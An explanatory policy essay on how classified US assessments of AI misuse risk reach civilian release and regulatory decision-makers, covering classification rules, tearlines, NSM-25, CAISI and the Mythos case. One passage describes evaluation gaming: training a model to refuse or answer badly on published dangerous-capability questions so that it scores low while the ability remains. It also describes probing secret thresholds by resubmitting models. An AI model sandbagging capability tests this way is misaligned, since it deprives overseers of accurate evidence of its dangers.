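# How classified assessments of AI misuse risk reach civilian release and regulatory decision-makers

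## What the assessments are and who makes the decisions

A misuse-risk assessment is a judgement of how much an AI model could help someone deliberately cause serious harm, for example by building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers, the companies that train the models, make these assessments, and so do governments. In the United States, some of the most consequential testing happens inside national-security agencies. These agencies classify their results, so by law only people whom the government has vetted and who need the results for their work can see them. Most of the people who decide whether to release, restrict or regulate a model work in companies and civilian offices, and many of them are not allowed to read the results.

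One example is the 2026 testing of Mythos, a model that its developer, Anthropic, held back from general release because it could find and exploit security flaws so quickly. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), more than 40 selected organisations had access to it in April. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies also tested it on the government's own systems. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told a Senate banking hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, attributing this to General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service. An unnamed official later gave a milder account, reported in AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026): Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which does not mean that it could exploit them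 in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

The difference between finding a flaw and breaking in matters a great deal to anyone who runs or supervises a bank. But a bank supervisor without a clearance can't check which of the two the test results support, because details of flaws in classified systems are almost certainly classified. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian agency that helps banks and power plants defend their networks. Axios reported that in April CISA had no access to Mythos while the NSA was using it, although an Anthropic official said the company had briefed CISA on what the model could do.

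### What goes into an assessment

An assessment combines a capability test, information about real adversaries, and a judgement of the consequences of misuse. People often talk as though the test were the whole assessment, probably because it is the part that produces a number.

In a capability test, evaluators give the model tasks that resemble the steps of an attack and measure how many it completes. They want to know what the model can do even when it would normally refuse, so developers often give them versions with reduced or removed safeguards, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian testing body in the US Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models.

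Information about adversaries covers who wants to do harm, what skills and materials they already have, and where they get stuck. The judgement of consequence covers what would follow if they succeeded. One rough way to put the pieces together, for any one group of attackers, is:

*added risk ≈ chance that the group tries × (chance of success with the model − chance of success without it) × harm if it succeeds*

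A capability test measures only the bracket in the middle, and often only half of it, because measuring success without the model requires a separate control group. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model raises a novice's chance of completing one difficult laboratory step from 5% to 25%. The model adds little risk for now if no group that wants the weapon has come close to that step, but the same result is an emergency if intelligence shows that two groups have everything else in place.

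Mythos is the subject of a current dispute of this kind. In June 2026 more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the US government to oppose its restrictions on Anthropic's newest models. According to AP, they called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and weaponising software flaws but "not uniquely good", and many of them said they regularly used other models for security work. If they are right, the restrictions deprive defenders of a good tool and do little to hinder attackers. The signatories have an interest in keeping their tools, but they are also the people most likely to know. Settling the dispute would take more than Mythos's own scores. It would require scores for rival models on the same tasks and some knowledge of what attackers actually use. Intelligence agencies collect that sort of information but do not publish it.

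Developers still have to turn scores into a decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released that June, treats the underlying model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It places the model below the next threshold, for novel weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that the version without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers. Anthropic released the model to the general public as Fable 5, with filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and to a small number of vetted partners as Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Because the underlying capabilities were the same, the different treatment depended on a judgment about who the users would be and what they would do. Describing attackers as "well-resourced" is also a claim about adversaries,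 and a company has limited means of finding out what such adversaries are doing.

Civilian bodies often know more than intelligence agencies about the consequences of misuse. A financial regulator knows which failures would stop payments and which would only be a nuisance, and CISA works with the operators who would have to patch the flaw. Information therefore has to travel in both directions, because an agency that does not share its test results also goes without the expertise it needs to judge how much they matter.

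### The vocabulary of classification

US rules sort classified information into three levels according to the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. To read any of it, a person ordinarily needs a clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation that can take months. The person must also have a "need to know", meaning that their work requires that particular item. For example, an official with a Top Secret clearance who works on trade sanctions has no right to browse weapons test results.

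The agency that produced the information can also keep control of it after sharing it. US intelligence agencies use a marking, ORCON ("originator controlled"), that requires recipients to get permission before passing a document on, even to another official with the right clearance. A civilian testing body that received a finding could therefore have to wait for the originating agency's permission before sharing it with another office.

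People may read and discuss the most sensitive intelligence only inside accredited secure facilities, which are built to resist eavesdropping and where phones are not allowed. A developer without such a facility cannot discuss this intelligence on its own premises, even if some of its staff have clearances.

Information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons falls under its own law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which makes it Restricted Data from the moment it exists, without any official having to decide that it is secret. An AI company therefore has difficulty testing its models for nuclear risks, because its staff may be unable to tell whether a model's answer is dangerously accurate without information they may not be allowed to have. Anthropic says it works with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the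 US nuclear arsenal, because nuclear information is sensitive.

### Who can decide what

The developer usually decides whether to release a model. Government testing in the United States is voluntary, and no agency has to approve a model before it goes on sale. Other bodies can make a release harder, narrower or more expensive, and a few can stop one in particular circumstances. The last column of the table gives the usual pattern, though individuals vary.

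| Body | What it can decide | Do its people normally hold clearances? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's executives and board | Whether to release, restrict, delay or withdraw a model | Mostly not; a few employees may |
| CAISI | What to test and what to advise; it cannot block a release | Some of those who do the testing |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office | Whether supplying a technology to foreigners needs a licence; penalties for breaches | Many do |
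| CISA | Warnings to industry; binding directives to federal civilian agencies about their own networks; no power over release | Many do |
| Treasury | Financial sanctions; guidance to banks; no direct power over release | Senior officials and intelligence staff |
| Congress | Laws, budgets, hearings and subpoenas | Members need none, though committee rules limit what they see; their staff do |
| US state regulators and attorneys general | Investigations and penalties under state law | Rarely |
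| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | Requests for information and evaluations of models; the Commission can fine a developer or restrict a model in the EU | Some hold EU clearances, which give no right to American material |
| British ministers | New legislation and general national-security powers; no AI-specific power to stop a release | They see secret material by virtue of office |

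Formal power is a poor guide to who shapes a decision. CAISI has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* also reports updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. But nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to heed CAISI, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, CAISI's director had reportedly received a technical briefing, and his office seems to have tested the model days earlier. In Transformer's account, which rests partly on unnamed sources, the outcome came from a contest among people the president listens to, including the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff. No statute lets the Treasury approve a model, but its secretary still had considerable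 influence over the decision.

CAISI's position has weakened since then. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), it had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

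Security agencies, by contrast, have taken on a larger role. The NSA has a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme, and a senior NSA official has said the agency wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, the NSA's director both sets the secret standard for dangerous cyber capability and determines which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement for lacking any outside check. Trump has also put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of a new AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". It can only make recommendations, and according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it has 120 days to report. These changes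 give people with security clearances more knowledge of the models' dangers, but company executives, most of whom have no clearance, still decide by default whether to release a model.

### Three questions about any finding

The complaint that decision-makers "can't see the classified results" can mean several things, and discussions of the subject often run them together. It helps to ask of any particular finding:

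1. Does anyone share it with the decision-maker at all?
2. Does it arrive in a form they can use, and before they have to decide?
3. May they act on it once they have it?

Assessments can go unshared for reasons other than classification. Until June 2026, CAISI published assessments that anyone could read, including state regulators and foreign governments. Then administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, told it to stop publishing while the government implemented the new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing internally. Giving more state regulators clearances would not have restored their access, because a clearance only lets a person read secret material that someone has chosen to share with them, and nobody was sharing these assessments.

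The NNSA's work with Anthropic was a success, and an unusually well-documented one, but it had problems of form and timing. NNSA staff spent a year probing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave the company a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine, written at a classification level that Anthropic's team could receive. The company used the list to build a filter. However, the list did not state how much the models could help a weapons programme, which an executive would want to know before a release. The year of testing was also much longer than the period set out in Executive Order 14409, under which the government asks developers for up to 30 days of access before a model goes to its first outside users. Even clearing a board of directors from scratch would take longer than that.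 Senator Warner's remark about Mythos, by contrast, reached a civilian audience quickly but was too vague for anyone to act on.

Permission to act is the least discussed of these problems and may be the hardest to fix. An employee with a clearance who reads an alarming finding at a secure facility cannot repeat it to uncleared colleagues. They can tell an uncleared chief executive only that they advise against the release and cannot explain why. If a regulator fines a company or orders a model off the market, the company can challenge the decision in court, where the regulator will have difficulty defending it if the main reason is secret. CAISI can receive the full finding but has no power to act on it.

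The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, also lacks direct regulatory powers, yet Transformer judges it more influential than CAISI. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, as interim director. Having people who work on both sides of the barrier may well partly explain its influence, but it is hard to be sure because UK AISI also has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

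## What is secret in an assessment and what can be passed on without it

US officials classify information piece by piece, so one assessment can contain both paragraphs that anyone may read and paragraphs restricted to a few people. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets four conditions for classifying information. The official must have formal authority to classify. The information must belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. It must concern one of eight subjects, including intelligence sources and methods, the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction. Finally, the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do.

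The ownership condition normally keeps an AI company's own tests outside the classification system, however alarming the results, unless the company did the work for the government or the results include nuclear weapons information. If the NSA runs nearly the same test on the same model, its result can be secret. An evaluator who thinks a result should be secret but lacks the authority to classify it must protect it and send it to an agency that has that authority. The agency then has 30 days to decide, which is as long as the entire early-access period the government requests under Executive Order 14409.

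### The parts of an assessment

In a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, many of the questions could probably appear in a textbook. The answer key is more sensitive, because correct answers to the hard questions amount to a set of instructions that experts have checked. Evaluators may therefore be able to show the questions to people who aren't allowed to see the answers. This is of limited use to a developer, who would learn what the model replied but not whether it was right.

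In a cyber test, the sensitive material is often a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Anyone who learns of the flaw before the maker fixes it can exploit it. Most of the reason for secrecy disappears once users have installed the fix. Until then, civilians also need this information most, because nobody can repair a product without knowing which product it is. An agency that wants to exploit the flaw against foreign targets has a reason to keep it secret for longer.

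The finding that a model broke into a well-defended network describes the model's abilities, but naming the network also reveals where the government is weak. The two kinds of information were hard to separate in the Mythos tests, which is probably one reason officials confirmed so little.

Threat intelligence is secret mainly because it could reveal its source. If a report states that a particular group is one step short of a weapon, the group may be able to work out who provided the information. The US classification order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of information from foreign governments does damage, so a British finding shared with Washington in confidence gets extra protection.

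A numerical threshold can reveal intelligence. In 1991 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, finished a review of classified and unclassified studies, including information on the amounts and types of explosive used in attacks on aircraft, and it based its minimum standards for bomb detectors on that review. Anyone who learned the smallest quantity a machine had to detect would know to carry less, and could guess how much the agency thought it took to bring down an aircraft. A public threshold for AI models would likewise show an attacker what level of capability officials regard as tolerable, and a developer could aim to stop just short of the threshold.

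The conclusion, for example that a model gives a novice substantial help, is usually the easiest part of an assessment to separate from the rest, but it often becomes secret because it comes from classified material. Only 1,661 officials could make an original decision to classify information in fiscal year 2024, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). But anyone who summarises classified material must carry its markings into the new document, so a sentence taken from a Secret paragraph starts out Secret. Unless the official who first classified the material can name an earlier end date, the secrecy lasts at least ten years, which is several generations of AI models.

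### How harmless facts become secret together

The order also allows officials to classify a collection of facts that are not secret individually, if together they reveal a connection that the separate facts do not and that connection itself qualifies for classification. Suppose evaluators build a test from forty questions, each taken from one of the many thousands of published microbiology papers. Anyone who sees which papers the government picked learns which steps its weapons experts consider difficult, and can skip the rest of the literature.

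Scores can combine in the same way. If an agency keeps its test secret but publishes a score for each of twenty publicly available models, an outsider could try many tasks on all twenty and look for those that rank the models in the same order as the published scores. Those tasks probably resemble the hidden ones. So an agency that has safely published nineteen scores may have a reason to withhold the twentieth, even though the refusal looks arbitrary from outside.

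This argument can justify withholding almost anything, since someone can always imagine another fact that would reveal a secret when combined with it. The main check is that the official still has to describe the damage that the connection would cause.

### The case for secret tests

The best argument for secrecy is that adversaries adapt. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) opposes the new American arrangements but accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. If a published cyber test covered web servers but left out the equipment that controls power stations, a hostile intelligence service would know where a model could be dangerous without the US government noticing. The agency can't avoid this by publishing only what its test covers, because a full list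 would also show what the test leaves out.

Another worry is that developers will train their models on published questions, whether by accident or on purpose. This raises the score on most benchmarks, but a company whose release depends on a test of dangerous capability wants a low score. It therefore has a motive to train the model to refuse those particular questions or answer them badly, and the underlying ability could remain.

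I think only the argument about adversaries needs classification.

Evaluators need only keep the questions private to stop developers from training on them, which they can do by contract. The government also has a category between public and classified information, Controlled Unclassified Information, which people without a clearance can hold if they follow handling rules. The Information Security Oversight Office reported that the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, had completed its policy for using the category by the end of fiscal year 2024. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, expected to complete its own at the end of 2029.

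An attacker who read the protocol for an AI misuse test would change their behaviour, as a disease in a drug trial would not. Airport bomb detection is therefore a closer match for AI than medicines and cars, which Hickok and Semafor both use as a comparison and which critics note do not go through secret tests. In *Criteria for Certification of Explosives Trace Detection Systems* (2002), the US airport-security agency, TSA, announced the standards that a detector had to meet. Parts of the full plan were classified and other parts were under a lesser restriction, but TSA explained that a prospective manufacturer could have the plan on request if it had the right authorisation and a genuine need to know. The company that had to meet the standard could therefore find out what it was. AI developers have a weaker assurance, because under the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced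 Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies share their classified cyber assessments with developers "as appropriate".

Secrecy causes problems even where it is justified. Hickok objects that smaller companies, researchers and journalists will have no way to know what the threshold is, how officials set it or whether they apply it consistently. Semafor doubts that there is much to hide yet, because the science of testing these models is so young. If so, secrecy may mostly conceal how weak the tests are. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment or conceal inefficiency, but only people with access to the information can tell whether officials have obeyed.

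### The evidence that agencies classify too much

Senior officials have complained for years that the classification system withholds too much. The Director of National Intelligence warned in a letter to two senators that flaws in the system "undermine our national security" by slowing the sharing of information with partners, overseers and the public (ODNI, 2022). The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, wrote to the president in 2025 of "longstanding systemic issues of overclassification". The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) lists overclassification among the board's areas of focus.

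Attempts at reform have not settled the matter. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* records. In 2024, Senators Ron Wyden and Jerry Moran were still pressing for changes to the 2009 order, in a letter published by Wyden's office (2024). The White House had led talks on new rules that year, but they produced no new policy.

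It is harder to establish how much information is wrongly classified. The oversight office inspected 161 classified documents in fiscal year 2024 and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them. The most common fault was a missing list of sources, which does not mean a document was wrongly classified. The office's findings on classification guides, the manuals staff use to decide what to mark as secret, are more worrying for AI. It reviewed nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the defence research agency DARPA, and found eight deficient. Three gave no specific reasons for classifying or left too much of the decision to the reader. Employees using such guides have to guess, and will probably choose secrecy, because a leak is more likely to end their career than unnecessary classification.

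In the same year, a government appeals panel ruled on 33 documents that people had asked agencies to declassify. The results were more striking, with 20 released in full, 6 released in part and 7 kept secret. However, people choose which documents to appeal for, and some of these were very old, including one set about Laos in 1961 and another about the 1991 Gulf War, so the original decisions may have been right at the time.

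Challenges from inside the government suggest that less information is wrongly classified. Employees disputed hundreds of classifications in one year, and agencies upheld only 8% of the challenges, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018). But the agencies were ruling on their own decisions. Neither figure is a good estimate of how much is wrongly classified, and neither concerns AI tests.

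For a release decision, delay may matter more than the error rate. The panel decided 14 appeals from declassification requests in the year and had about 1,200 waiting. Only people with authorised access can use the internal route, so an uncleared executive can't challenge the classification of a finding about their own company's model.

One case suggests a more modest remedy. Someone with access to NSA material challenged its classification, and the panel sided with the NSA but told it to mark in finer detail which portions were secret. Such marking makes it much easier to pass on the rest.

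### How an agency produces an unclassified summary

Here is an invented passage from a secret report:

> On 3 March the model broke into a supply network at a naval base through an unpatched flaw in a named brand of remote-access software. It needed no human help in seven of ten attempts. We judge with moderate confidence, based on an informant's account, that a foreign service is looking for flaws of this kind.

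And here is what an agency might release from it:

> In most attempts, the model can break into some networks without human help by exploiting a flaw in remote-access software. We judge with moderate confidence that a foreign service is looking for such flaws. Operators should restrict remote access from outside.

Intelligence agencies call the second version a tearline. To get from one to the other, they go through roughly these steps.

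1. *Identify the reader.* Under ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), authors should establish before publication who will use a report and what classification those people can receive. If similar information of similar credibility exists at two levels of secrecy, they should use the lower one.

2. *Mark each portion.* The originating agency must show which parts of the document are classified, and at what level. ODNI's *ICD 710*, its directive on markings, requires the lowest appropriate classification and the least restrictive limits on distribution. It treats these as separate decisions, so a paragraph can be rightly Secret and still carry needless limits on who may forward it.

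3. *Separate the sources from the substance.* ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a directive of 2012, defines a tearline as a portion that gives the substance of a report without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operational details. In the invented passage the author removed the base, the date, the brand and the informant. The directive also lets authors leave out covert action, counterintelligence and some material from foreign governments.

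4. *Compare the two versions.* A summary may be vaguer than the original but must not contradict it. Facts, judgements, confidence levels and the language of probability all have to match. "Most attempts" is a fair rendering of seven in ten. "Moderate confidence" has to stay moderate, even if a stronger phrase would get the reader's attention.

5. *Get the originator's approval.* A requester states who will receive the text and what they will use it for, and may propose wording, but the agency that produced the information must approve it. An ordinary request generally requires an answer within seven days, and an urgent one, about an imminent threat, within 24 hours. An agency that refuses must give a justification.

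6. *Keep the summary current.* If the agency changes its view of a source's credibility, it must tell the people who received the tearline.

In the invented case, the version passed on omits the brand name, which is what a network operator would most want to know. An agency could separately tell the software's maker which product is involved. It could also publish the finding first and name the product once the fix is out.

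With a classified annex, the author instead writes an open document and puts the secret part in a separate attachment. Executive Order 13526 requires this, whenever practicable, if only a small portion of a document is secret. Congress does this for intelligence spending. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Report 119-51* gives the total request for the national intelligence programme in fiscal year 2026, $81.9 billion, and has a classified annex. A civilian body such as CAISI, whose work is mostly unclassified, could do the same. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2025) is at the other extreme. Its public page has little more than a title and a notice that no redacted version is available.

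The tearline rules apply to the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, but fit AI assessments imperfectly. The directive requires tearlines for certain reports that contain threat information, and a benchmark score may not count as such a report. It exempts finished analyses that draw on all sources. A full misuse-risk assessment would probably fall under this exemption, so someone would have to request a summary. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal to the head of that agency. Only the heads of intelligence agencies can take an unresolved dispute to the Director of National Intelligence, so CAISI or a developer would need one of them to do so on its behalf.

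### Four forms a finding can take

An agency that agrees to share information must still decide how much to share. The table compares four forms of disclosure, from the shortest to the fullest.

| Form | What the recipient can do with it | What an adversary might learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Apply a fixed rule, such as no release without a pass | Roughly where the threshold lies, if enough results are known |
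| Band, such as weak or strong | Match the response to the degree of danger | Where two or more thresholds lie |
| Recommended safeguard | Build it, or require it, without knowing the full reason | Which requests or users worry the agency |
| Full narrative | Question the evidence and weigh the costs | Most of what the agency knows, which is why it usually stays with cleared readers |

Bomb detectors show what a pass-or-fail result leaves out. Engineers can run a detector at many settings and plot how often it catches explosives against how often it raises a false alarm. A certification test, as the National Academies described it, measures only the conditions in the specification and ends in a pass or a fail. Someone who knows only that a detector passed must accept the certifier's balance between missed bombs and false alarms, because choosing a different one requires the whole curve.

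The US government already uses bands for terrorism warnings. It issues an "Elevated" alert for a credible threat that is general in timing and target, or for a significant trend, and an "Imminent" alert for a credible threat that is specific and impending. Both require information good enough to justify recommending protective measures, so a police chief or stadium manager can act on an alert without seeing the intelligence.

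A recommended safeguard goes further in that direction. The NNSA's list of indicators for Anthropic's nuclear filter was an example. But the recipient can't judge whether the safeguard is worth the burden, or whether a less burdensome one would be enough.

### A worked example: what a band adds

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that a secret test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are harmless. The test flags 90 from each group, or 18% of all models, so a flagged model has a 50% chance of being dangerous.

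Now suppose the agency splits its flags in two. A strong flag goes to 60% of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones, and a weak flag to 30% and 9%. For a strong flag the chance of danger is

*(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.060 ÷ 0.069 ≈ 87%*

and the same calculation for a weak flag gives 0.030 ÷ 0.111, or about 27%.

| Result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance of danger |
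|---|---|---|---|
| Strong flag | 60 | 9 | 87% |
| Weak flag | 30 | 81 | 27% |
| Any flag | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| No flag | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |

A regulator who delays any model with more than a 40% chance of being dangerous would delay all 180 flagged models, or 18% of the total, if told only which models are flagged. If also told the band of each flag, the regulator would delay only the 69 models with strong flags, or 6.9% of the total, and the number of harmless models delayed would fall from 90 to 9.

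But the 30 dangerous models with weak flags are now released. Whether the trade is a good one depends on how bad each kind of error is. A regulator who draws the line at 40% is in effect treating the release of a dangerous model as one and a half times as bad as the delay of a harmless one. If each needless delay counts as 1 unit of harm and each dangerous release as 1.5, the total harm falls from 105 units to 69.

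A ratio of 1.5 is far too low for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people. If a dangerous release is 20 times as bad as a needless delay, the regulator should delay any model with more than about a 5% chance of danger. That includes every flagged model in either band, so the band doesn't affect the decision. In this example, the band matters only to regulators whose cut-off lies between 27% and 87%, and it can make some of them stricter. A regulator with a cut-off of 60% would delay no models if it saw only the flags, but would delay the 69 models with strong flags if it also saw the bands. Bands are therefore more useful for choosing among responses, such as extra safeguards for a weak flag and a halt for a strong one, than for a simple choice between release and delay when the risk is catastrophic.

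The regulator also couldn't do this calculation from the word "strong" alone. It would need the share of models that are dangerous and the test's error rates, and the agency may want to keep the error rates secret because they show how often the test misses dangerous models. The agency could do the calculation itself and send only the result, "about 87%". But it would struggle to defend such an exact figure, because there are too few frontier models, and too few known cases of serious misuse, to measure the error rates well.

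The band may also reveal sensitive information, because it creates a second threshold for an adversary to find. Anyone who knows that one public model received a strong flag and another a weak one can run both and look for what only the first can do, which is a clue to what the government considers serious. A developer that could resubmit altered versions of a model would learn more. It could find one threshold on a scale of 1,000 steps in about ten tests by halving the range each time, and both in about twenty, though noisy results would require more tests.

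Limiting resubmissions would help protect the test, as would giving the band to the regulator and only a pass or fail to the developer. An agency could also issue a single band for all kinds of harm, so that nobody could tell whether biology or hacking had caused a strong flag. That would protect the test better, but the regulator would not know which safeguard to require.

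## The federal rules for sharing test results, 2024 to 2026

For nineteen months, a presidential order required federal agencies that tested AI models for safety to give their results to a civilian office within 30 days of finishing a test. The requirement was in section 3.3 of Biden (2024), *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, usually called NSM-25. The office did not have to ask for the results, as people often must under the tearline rules. President Trump rescinded the memorandum on 5 June 2026, and the public text of its replacement contains no similar requirement.

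### The channel on paper

The civilian office was the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NSM-25 made the institute the developers' main contact in government and put it in charge of voluntary, unclassified testing before release, covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models' ability to act on their own. The Commerce Secretary re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025.

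The memorandum assigned classified testing to the agencies that held the relevant secrets. The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid tests of whether a model, if misused, could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA, had the same period to work towards tests for nuclear and radiological risks, on computers that could hold Restricted Data and classified threat information. The memorandum also called for classified biological and chemical tests, on a slower schedule.

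The main transfers of information were these:

| Who had to share | With whom | What | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any agency that ran or funded safety tests | The institute | The results | 30 days after finishing, subject to protections for classified and controlled information |
| The institute | The developer, the national security adviser and, "as appropriate", other agencies | Risks found in its own first tests, and possible mitigations | Before the model's release |
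| The institute | The developer | Any agency's finding that a model could be used to harm public safety significantly, with recommendations | No deadline |
| The institute | The President | A summary of findings, of whether mitigation was necessary and worked, and of how good the tests were | Within 270 days, then at least yearly |
| The Energy Department | The President | A summary of each nuclear evaluation, and whether anyone needed to act on it | Within 270 days, then at least yearly |

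Sending everything through one office made sense because that office could combine different agencies' findings. The NSA might find that a model was weak at hacking on its own, while the institute found that it was good at writing convincing messages to trick employees. Neither result is very alarming alone, but an office that had both could see that the model might help with a whole attack. A developer would also have a single government contact, which matters when three agencies want different safeguards.

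### The classification proviso

The 30-day duty applied "consistent with applicable protections for classified and controlled information". An agency could read this as requiring it to share the document over a secure network and only with people who had the right clearance, or as allowing it not to share the document.

Suppose the NSA finds that an unreleased model can take over a particular make of controller used in water plants. It could invite two cleared employees of the institute to read the full report in a secure room. It could instead send a one-line notice that the model had done well on a cyber test, or send nothing, on the ground that nobody at the institute needs to know which controller failed. An official could defend any of these choices under the wording, and sharing less lowers the official's risk of trouble if something leaks.

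The invitation to the secure room shares the finding only with the institute, and an ORCON (originator-controlled) marking could prevent the institute from passing it on. NSM-25 made the institute responsible for telling the developer about serious dangers, but it didn't require the agency that ran the test to write a version the developer could read. The institute could therefore have a duty to tell the developer about a finding without having permission to do so.

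Deleting the proviso wouldn't have worked. Restricted Data is protected by an act of Congress, which a president's memorandum can't override, and no intelligence agency would willingly reveal its sources to people without clearances. A more realistic fix would have been to also require agencies to write a less secret summary whenever they couldn't share the full result. The proviso covered "controlled" as well as classified information, so an agency could have used it to withhold unclassified results that it had put under handling rules.

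### Other places where a finding could stop

The deadlines meant that test results could arrive too late to inform a decision about release. If the NNSA received a model on 1 March, NSM-25 gave the Energy Department up to 30 days, until 31 March, to complete its initial nuclear evaluation, and another 30 days, until 30 April, to pass the results to the institute. The developer could have released the model on 15 April, before the results were due, without either it or the government breaking a rule. The 30 days for sharing also began only when a test was complete, and the testing agency decided when that was.

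It was also unclear which tests the 30-day duty covered. The duty applied to "safety testing and evaluations", but NSM-25 separately let agencies test models to decide whether to buy them, and it put tests of models for the government's own national-security use outside the institute's responsibilities. An intelligence agency that tried a model on its own networks might learn a great deal about what an attacker could do with it, but could still argue that it was assessing a tool it might want to use and did not have to share the results with the institute.

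Because testing was voluntary, a developer could also prevent a finding altogether by declining to hand over its model.

Section 3.3 hardly mentioned regulators. The export-control office is in the same department as the institute, so an official could have passed a finding to it, but the only provision for doing so was a general allowance for telling other agencies "as appropriate". Congress, state regulators and the public were not among the recipients. Even if every agency had complied fully, the developer, the institute and the White House would have been the best informed.

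### Whether agencies shared their results

Public documents don't show whether any agency met the 30-day deadline. The institute's first report to the President was due in July 2025, six months into a new administration, and neither CAISI nor the White House appears to have released it or confirmed that it exists. On his first day back in office, Trump had revoked the executive order that called for the memorandum. Agencies may well have assumed that he would soon revoke the memorandum too.

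The indirect evidence is mixed. In the best-documented transfer of a finding from classified testing, the NNSA seems to have given its list of indicators for Anthropic's nuclear filter directly to the company. This was good for Anthropic, but it suggests that the institute wasn't essential even where the process worked.

The Mythos case is more troubling. NSM-25 was still formally in force in April 2026, when the NSA was using the model. If the agency completed a safety test that month, CAISI should have had the results by the end of May. Transformer's account of CAISI's part in the June restrictions doesn't show whether CAISI's director had any such results. The NSA could have argued that its work with Mythos was not a safety test.

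OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer. This may mean that CAISI was not passing on many serious findings from its own tests and from other agencies. But a developer might also leave out American findings because they were classified or because its agreement with CAISI required confidentiality. CAISI may also have found less than UK AISI, given its smaller budget and staff.

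This evidence fits selective, informal sharing better than a routine handover of results after every test. It is weak, though, because a channel for classified results would leave few public traces even if it worked perfectly.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

In November 2024, a month after NSM-25, the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, where agencies could share test results informally. Its first members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, including the NSA and CISA, and from the National Institutes of Health.

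In May 2026 NIST described it as a group of experts from across government who may take part in CAISI's evaluations and who "regularly provide feedback". This is the clearest official statement that people from the security agencies were in regular contact with the civilian testers. But their feedback need not include test results. An NSA expert can improve a civilian test by pointing out that a task is too easy, without revealing how the same model did on the NSA's own tasks.

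That kind of help can still be valuable. Suppose CAISI plans to test whether a model can find flaws in ten kinds of software, and a cleared expert suggests replacing two of them. CAISI now has a better test, perhaps one it can run without any classified material, and the expert hasn't had to reveal the intelligence behind the suggestion. But CAISI doesn't know how much weight to give the two replacements and can't explain to a developer why it chose them.

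The taskforce also depends on what its members' agencies are willing to share, and since June 2026 no public order has required those agencies to share anything.

### The agreements with developers

Besides help from other agencies, CAISI needs access to models, which it gets through voluntary agreements. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and by May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated them to reflect the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST says the agreements allow testing before and after release and support information-sharing and voluntary product improvements.

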